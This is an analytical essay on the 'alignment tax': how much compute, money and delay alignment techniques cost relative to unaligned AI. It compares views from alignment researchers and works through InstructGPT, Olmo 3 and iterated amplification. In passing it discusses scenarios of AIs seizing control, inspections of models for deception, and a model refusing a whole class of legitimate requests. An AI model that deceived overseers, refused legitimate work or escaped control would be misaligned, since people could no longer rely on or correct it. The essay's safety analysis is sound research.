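Leike expects a much higher performance tax to be tolerable when developers use AI to do alignment research. Everyone benefits from the results and researchers should share them freely, so the AI doing the research doesn't have to compete with other AI. He thinks a 10-fold or even 100-fold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do.

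In one of his scenarios, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment research. Suppose an untaxed AI could do that research for 1% of the new system's development cost. With a tax of 1,000%, the research costs

1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of the development cost. The tax sounds ruinous but applies to a small amount of work. A 100-fold tax is another matter. It would raise the same research to 101% of the development cost, so the developer would have to spend more on alignment than on the rest of the system. To keep the total near 11%, the untaxed research would have to cost only about 0.1%.

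Leike adds that this works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's. Otherwise the taxes compound, because each generation does the alignment research for the next. If the tax starts at 1,000% and triples each time, research that would cost 1% without a tax costs 11% for the first new generation, 31% for the second and 91% for the third.

In his other scenario, a fixed amount of research produces an alignment method that works for every future system. The percentage then hardly matters, and people only need to raise enough money to pay for the discovery before it is too late. For example, if the research would cost $2 billion without a tax and people can raise $100 billion, they can afford a 1,000% tax, which makes the total $22 billion, but not a 10,000% tax, which makes it $202 billion.

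The higher tolerance applies to compute and money but not to time. Leike expects that if alignment research falls behind capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which would be very hard to coordinate. The tax also has to be finite, since a larger budget won't help an AI that can't do the research at all.

### Whether to insist on the strict standard

Some alignment researchers think zero tax is unattainable. Some testing helps a company build a better product, but past a certain point the same staff and compute would improve capabilities more if used elsewhere. Keeping people involved in decisions slows a system down, and giving it unrestricted internet access makes it both more useful and more dangerous. On this view, a trade-off between safety and capability is no reason to reject a technique. Researchers should first ask whether its tax is infinite and, if it isn't,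 try to minimize it.

One critic objected that a smaller alignment tax isn't always better, because society also needs techniques that it can force selfish developers to use. A safeguard with a high tax might then be worth more than one with a low tax if inspectors can verify only the first. The reply was that a low tax and enforceability both help. Governments enforce monetary taxes, but far more people would evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%.

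Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worried that nobody would find out if Christiano's requirements were unnecessary or impossible. His example was security, the requirement that a technique work even in the worst case. Researchers might spend years trying to prove that AI is robust when no proof is possible, even though every system people train happens to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

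Shah thought only conceptual arguments could reveal a fundamental obstacle. He was pessimistic about finding them, but less sure of this because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important. His objection applies at least as well to sublinear overhead. Even if alignment's share of the total stays at 10% for years, a better technique might still reduce it, so experiments alone can't show that sublinear overhead is unachievable.

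Christiano replied that understanding why the standard fails would itself be one of the main results of alignment research. It would guide less ambitious projects and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. He also described a possible obstacle to Dai, an AI that learns to predict how people rate translations and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. He said there might be no way to make such a system both aligned and competitive, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. He hadn't proved this, but a specific possible obstacle gives researchers something to investigate and makes Shah's endless search less likely.

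Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets a lower standard. He counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely put the agents' main beneficial abilities to use, and have avoided a disaster in which AIs seize control. The tax only has to be low enough to prevent such a disaster given the competition that actually exists, which he calls adequately competitive safety. He doesn't require fully competitive safety, the ability to keep up with even extremely reckless developers all the way to the most powerful AI possible.

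One of Carlsmith's reasons is that reckless developers don't want to lose control of their AI either, so better information or shared safety techniques might make them more careful. Another is that a safe superintelligence could help with the remaining problems. But he accepts that one developer could solve the problem in his sense and still be too late, because a more reckless developer has more power or is about to lose control of its own AI.

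Adequate safety is the more reasonable goal but harder to use as a test, because the acceptable overhead depends on rivals whose progress a developer can only estimate. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a 20% overhead delays the developer by about 37 days. That delay might be adequate if the only dangerous rival is two months behind. If the rival is one month behind, it would finish first, and safety would depend on whether it used the technique too.

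## Combining several costs into one verdict

The developer in that example had a single cost, 20% more compute, but most techniques have several. The same technique might lower a model's scores, lengthen its training and delay its release by a month. To reach one verdict, a developer has to sort these costs into types and decide how much of one type is worth how much of another.

### Three ways to sort the costs

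Kokotajlo sorts them into performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building a system and running it, and speed counts as part of performance.

Hubinger distinguishes only two types of competitiveness: training competitiveness (whether a team could train the system without losing its lead) and performance competitiveness (whether the finished system would do the jobs people want done).

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates a performance tax, a development tax (the effort and money spent on alignment) and a time-to-deployment tax. Leike measures the time-to-deployment tax from when the pretrained model is ready to when a sufficiently aligned model is ready.

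The same problem can therefore fall under different headings:

| Problem | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores lower | Performance | Performance | Performance |
| Training takes more compute | Cost | Training | Development |
| Each answer takes more compute | Cost | Performance, if it prices out users | Performance |
| Post-training takes three months longer | Date | Training | Time to deployment |
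| Nobody has invented the technique yet | Date | Training | Development |

Hubinger combines money and time under the label "training". That suits his question, because a team can lose its lead by running out of either. But a proposal that fails his test might need more funding or an earlier start, and the label doesn't show which.

Kokotajlo combines the costs of building and running an AI. Someone discussing his post objected that developers can bear a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, such as the cost of human approval that an AI still needs after release. Kokotajlo expected running costs to matter much less than building costs for control of the future. That is hard to reconcile with one of his own scenarios, an economy of billions of AI agents, where most of the expense would probably come from running them.

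Leike merges lost performance with running costs, since he measures the loss by the inference compute that would make up for it.

One objection to Hubinger's division was that more training usually improves performance, so a weak system may just need more training. The reply was that most training methods level off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did, and further improvement then requires better algorithms. That seems right for a single model, though a developer can often get past the plateau by paying to train a larger one.

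Between them, these writers and their readers have merged every pair of performance, cost and date. Hubinger joins cost with date, and Christiano joins performance with cost. Another participant joined performance with date, because the performance of most approaches will depend on how much research has gone into them. Kokotajlo later said he liked Leike's division somewhat more than his own.

### Whether one number is enough

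Christiano told Kokotajlo that he usually thinks of performance and cost as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because people can nearly always trade one for the other. Even the performance of nuclear weapons can be expressed as the cost of an equally destructive bombing campaign with conventional explosives.

For very large gaps, he suggested counting in steps of 10%. Spending 1,000 times as much on an old technology would change it in ways that are hard to foresee. But there may be a series of technologies, each 10% cheaper than the one before, and comparing neighbours is easy. The steps compound, so after ten of them the price has fallen by 65%, and the first technology costs about 2.9 times as much as the last. A thousandfold gap takes about 66 steps.

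This requires the technologies in between to exist. For alignment, these would be systems with progressively weaker alignment training, and developers rarely build such a series.

Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate between performance and price depends on what kind of competition decides the future. He had described three, without claiming that they were the most likely:

- In a sudden takeoff, which he calls FOOM, one laboratory's AI reaches a level at which it improves extremely fast while its costs fall. The laboratory gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Date matters most. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses.
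- In a gradual economic takeover, growth speeds up over several decades until billions of AI agents dominate the economy and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future, so cost and performance matter most and date hardly matters.
- In a final conflict, several factions spend almost a decade on propaganda, alliances and other manoeuvres. Clever strategy beats economic strength. Performance matters most, because leaders need the most capable AI advisers and care much less about their price.

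A proposal can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. Kokotajlo's example is value learning, which trains leading AI systems to have human values. He expected it to be cheap and very capable but late, because it is hard to get right. It would suit the gradual takeover but come too late for the sudden takeoff. Another proposal, impact regularization, designs AI to avoid having large effects on the world. Such an AI might do well in the ordinary economy but would be a poor adviser to a world leader, whose decisions are supposed to have large effects. He described these as quick judgements.

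He also qualified the first scenario. If there are only a few major AI projects and all are fairly responsible, they might hold back a dangerous design they could already build, so a safer design could arrive later and still win.

His reply to Christiano gave two exchange rates. In the gradual takeover, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In the final conflict, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. Write v for the factor by which the price would have to fall, so that v is 4 in one future and 100 in the other. If an aligned system has a fraction c of the baseline's capability, its disadvantage is equivalent to

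overhead = v^(log₂(1/c)) − 1

| Capability relative to the baseline | Gradual takeover (v = 4) | Final conflict (v = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 101% |
| 50% | 300% | 9,900% |

A technique that makes an AI 10% less capable could therefore be tolerable in one future and ruinous in the other. This is a strong reason not to quote X without describing the competition.

But Christiano and Kokotajlo partly mean different exchange rates. Christiano's overhead is the extra compute an aligned system needs to recover its lost performance, while Kokotajlo's rate is what that performance is worth in a competition. A developer needs both. If 30% more compute would restore the lost 10% of capability, a developer in the gradual takeover should accept the weaker system, because the loss is equivalent to a disadvantage of only 23%. In the final conflict, it should use the extra compute, which reduces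 its disadvantage from 101% to 30%.

So the two futures may differ much less than the table suggests, as long as money can buy the performance. Kokotajlo's rate is the only one left to use when money can't, as with a model that refuses a whole class of legitimate requests.

He also thought that small disadvantages matter more in a longer competition. Over decades, designs that sacrifice a little of what people value could slowly displace the others, but with almost no time, nobody would finish aligning anything. He suggested hoping for a competition of intermediate length.

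### Choosing between two methods

If one method is no worse than another on any measure and better on at least one, it is the better choice whatever the exchange rate between measures. For example, a method that adds 40% compute and no delay is better than one that adds 45% compute and a month of delay in all three of Kokotajlo's futures.

Usually each method is better in some way. Suppose method A adds 40% to compute and causes no delay, while method B adds 5% to compute and three months. The finished systems are equally capable. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the baseline's grows by g^(1/4) in three months. B's total disadvantage is then

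1.05 × g^(1/4) − 1

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Total for A | Total for B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40% | 25% | B |
| 4-fold | 40% | 48% | A |
| 6-fold | 40% | 64% | A |
| 20-fold | 40% | 122% | A |

The break-even point is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. A developer that can't measure g precisely may still know whether it is above or below 3.2. Alternatively, the developer can hold g at six and calculate how much delay is acceptable. B is then better if it takes less than about 59 days longer.

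The better method may still not be competitive. With a tolerance of 50% and sixfold growth, A passes and B fails, but with a tolerance of 20%, both fail at every growth rate in the table.

The calculation assumes that B delays every new model by three months. If the delay happens only once, while engineers set up the method, B's disadvantage on later models is 5%. The calculation also assumes that the harm from falling behind grows gradually. In a sudden takeoff, a three-month delay could lose everything, which no value of g can represent.

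A developer could avoid the exchange rate by setting a separate limit for each cost, such as 50% for compute and one month for delay. Under these limits, A would pass and B would fail. Separate limits are easy to check, but they reject a method that exceeds the delay limit by a day even if it is excellent otherwise.

### Money as the common unit

Companies already pay for compute and labour and lose sales when a product is late, so money is the obvious common unit. For compute, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

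cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assume that GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, cost $1.50–3.00 an hour each and run at 15–35% utilisation during pretraining. Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed, in operations per second, that it actually reaches. On these figures, 10^24 FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

An operation also takes more GPU time in some stages of training than in others. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses the chips inefficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, lists about 4,000 GPU-hours for post-training and 235,000 for pretraining, a ratio of 1.7%. Measured in operations, the ratio was only about 0.65%. Post-training would therefore meet a 1% tolerance measured in operations but exceed one measured in GPU-hours.

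The same price can also be a minor expense for one developer and a major one for another. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. An alignment technique that cost $50 million would equal about 0.5% of Anthropic's figure for one quarter and about 35% of MiniMax's for a year.

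Developers who copy a technique may pay less than the one who invented it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went on experiments and generating data. A follower that knows which ideas work could skip many of those experiments, so final runs should be a larger share of its spending. Among followers, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax but 12.3% at Z.ai, which is not far from OpenAI's. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle whether followers pay less.

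The price of a month's delay varies most, because it depends on what customers would have paid for the new model. In the earlier example, suppose training the unaligned model costs $100 million. Method A then adds $40 million, and method B adds $5 million plus three months of lost sales. B is cheaper only if the developer loses less than about $11.7 million for each month of delay. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. B could therefore be cheaper for a small company and A for a large one.

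A cost stated as a percentage of spending can also leave out delays. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety's effect on the race is too small to matter. One critic cites its author's estimate that proposed US safety rules would add only 1–2% overhead. If such rules also delayed each release by two weeks, sixfold growth would turn a 2% overhead into about 9%, which is still small but more than four times the original figure.

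Finally, a market price includes only what the developer gains or loses. In a final conflict or a sudden takeoff, most of the loss would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a good historical test because OpenAI published figures for several of its costs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI first trained the model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which drew on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts and another set of 31,000 prompts for the model to answer during training.

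Training InstructGPT added little to the compute used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. For the largest InstructGPT, learning from examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the version with reinforcement learning took 60, together at most 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI likewise put the method's compute and data at less than 2% of what pretraining used.

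Leike's guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost also includes the researchers, the contractors and the software they had to build, so it is several times the compute figure. If the acceptable extra cost is 10%, InstructGPT passes on compute but may pass or fail on money.

It does worst on time. Leike recalls that the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI had to collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect rankings, train the reward model, run reinforcement learning and do human evaluation in sequence, debugging each stage. If effective compute was already growing sixfold a year, nine months was equivalent to an overhead of 283%. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code and produce a fairly good model within three months, equivalent to 57%. Both figures overstate the overhead of alignment alone, because some of that time went into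 making GPT-3 a better product.

Whether the model performs worse than GPT-3 depends on the test. Reinforcement learning made it worse at answering questions about a text (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), choosing the sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining text into reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, instead of mixing in pretraining text, worked less well.

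Contractors who compared answers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Compute per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a customer with the same preference could have used the smaller model and cut inference compute by about 99%. This large negative overhead would very quickly outweigh the extra training compute.

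The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because most of the prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models and plain GPT-3 is a weak proxy baseline. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks with written instructions, which is closer to what a developer might do without human feedback. Against the same reference model, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, the FLAN version 30% and the T0 version 27%. Human feedback clearly made a better product. But nobody published a comparison with a GPT-3 trained on equally good feedback about helpfulness and none about safety, so the tax on safety alone is unknown.

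### What post-training costs now

InstructGPT's 1.8% is out of date for models that reason at length before they answer. The best public figures are for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for each stage. The 32-billion-parameter version took 1.10 million GPU-hours before post-training, which added 2.3% for the model that answers directly and 10.4% for the one that reasons first.

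Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. During it, the reasoning model repeatedly generated answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens, to problems that a program could grade. Generating these answers used 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to that model.

Counting operations would give a very different result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the network to write an answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and then a training step. A training step takes about three times as many operations as a single pass, so writing accounts for only a fifth of the total. The two papers study different models, but the gap between a fifth and 87% is too wide for that alone to explain.

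Post-training can add proportionally more to calendar time than to compute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, reported days because they thought a single dollar figure unrepresentative. The reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and nine days of post-training, so post-training added 19% to the time but only about 10% to the GPU-hours. The team had to try several settings at each stage and lost at least a day to unstable machines. After the release, they continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1, which raised the time added by post-training to 64%.

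Counting experiments also raises post-training's share of computing. Across the Olmo 3 family, the final post-training runs used 10% as many GPU-hours as the final runs of earlier training. The ratio rose to 27% when Morrison and colleagues included failed runs and trials. Neither figure includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

These percentages are best read as upper bounds on the overhead of whatever alignment training took place after pretraining. They are not themselves alignment taxes, because Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding.

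### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is harder to judge because nobody has built a full version. In its simplest form, which Hubinger lists as imitative amplification, a model learns over repeated rounds to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help.

Kokotajlo rated the method decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. His cost rating was only a rough impression of the versions that existed in 2020. On performance, he argued that if the method produces an AI that can do whatever a person could do with a lot of time, that AI will still be much less capable than a full superintelligence.

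Christiano answered that the goal was to match the baseline on both cost and performance, to within about 10% overhead. He didn't know whether that was possible. The overhead would be small if producing the training signal took little compute compared with training the model, or if only a minority of training examples needed it. When Kokotajlo welcomed this, the reply was that the best current version would be neither competitive nor safe to scale up.

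The 10% target is demanding, by a rough calculation. Suppose the person consults the model 20 times for each training question, and each of the model's answers is as long as the final one. A training step takes about three times the compute of writing an answer of the same length, so the consultations add 20/3, or 667%, to the compute for training on that question. To keep the overhead at 10%, the developer could use amplified answers for only 1.5% of the questions. This calculation excludes the person's time, although Hubinger notes that the model could replace the person on some questions, especially those where it is confident.

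Hubinger adds two conditions. First, the model must learn a much more compact way of reaching its answers than the long consultations it imitates, or training it will be too expensive. Second, the model must be transparent enough to pass the regular inspections for deception that an overseer carries out in his version. If it isn't, the project stalls, however little compute the model uses.

The method may still be viable despite Kokotajlo's low ratings for its cost and performance. He thought that in a sudden takeoff, an amplified AI would already be capable enough to start the rapid improvement, and that the first project to get that far could attract plenty of money. He also thought the amplified AI could help solve alignment for a more powerful system. Another participant argued that trillions of safe AIs, each able to do what a person could do given a lot of time, would probably be enough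 to get humanity out of danger. By that use-based standard, the method could succeed without matching the best unaligned AI.

Christiano said its date-competitiveness would depend on how quickly people worked out how to do it, and nobody can schedule that research. Others pointed out that researchers must also learn how to ensure that a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on, which could delay almost any method that relies on large neural networks.

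### Verdicts by baseline and unit

The table allows 10% extra resources and no loss of performance, and it converts delays by assuming sixfold yearly growth. For Olmo 3, it counts all post-training as alignment, which gives the highest overhead consistent with the Olmo 3 figures.

| System | Baseline | Unit or measure | Result | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Pretrained GPT-3 | Training compute | Under 2% extra | Yes |
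| InstructGPT | Pretrained GPT-3 | Development cost | 5–20% extra | Uncertain |
| InstructGPT | Pretrained GPT-3 | Wall-clock time | 9 months, or 283% | No |
| InstructGPT, later process | Pretrained GPT-3 | Wall-clock time | 3 months, or 57% | No |
| InstructGPT | Pretrained GPT-3 | Contractors' preference | Preferred 85% of the time | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Pretrained GPT-3 | SQuAD, DROP and translation | Lower scores | No |
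| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on public instructions | Contractors' preference | Won 73%, against 27–30% | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Helpful-only GPT-3 | Any | No published comparison | Unknown |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Same model before post-training | GPU-hours | 10.4% extra | Narrowly no |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Same model before post-training | Wall-clock time | 19% extra | No |
| Iterated amplification, 2020 versions | Same ingredients | Compute and performance | Short of the 10% target | No |
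| Iterated amplification, full version | Same ingredients | Compute | Target of about 10% | Unknown |
| Iterated amplification, full version | Best possible AI | Performance | Well below superintelligence, in Kokotajlo's view | No |
| Iterated amplification, full version | Uses such as advice and analysis | Performance | Enough if people can break hard tasks into easier ones | Possibly |
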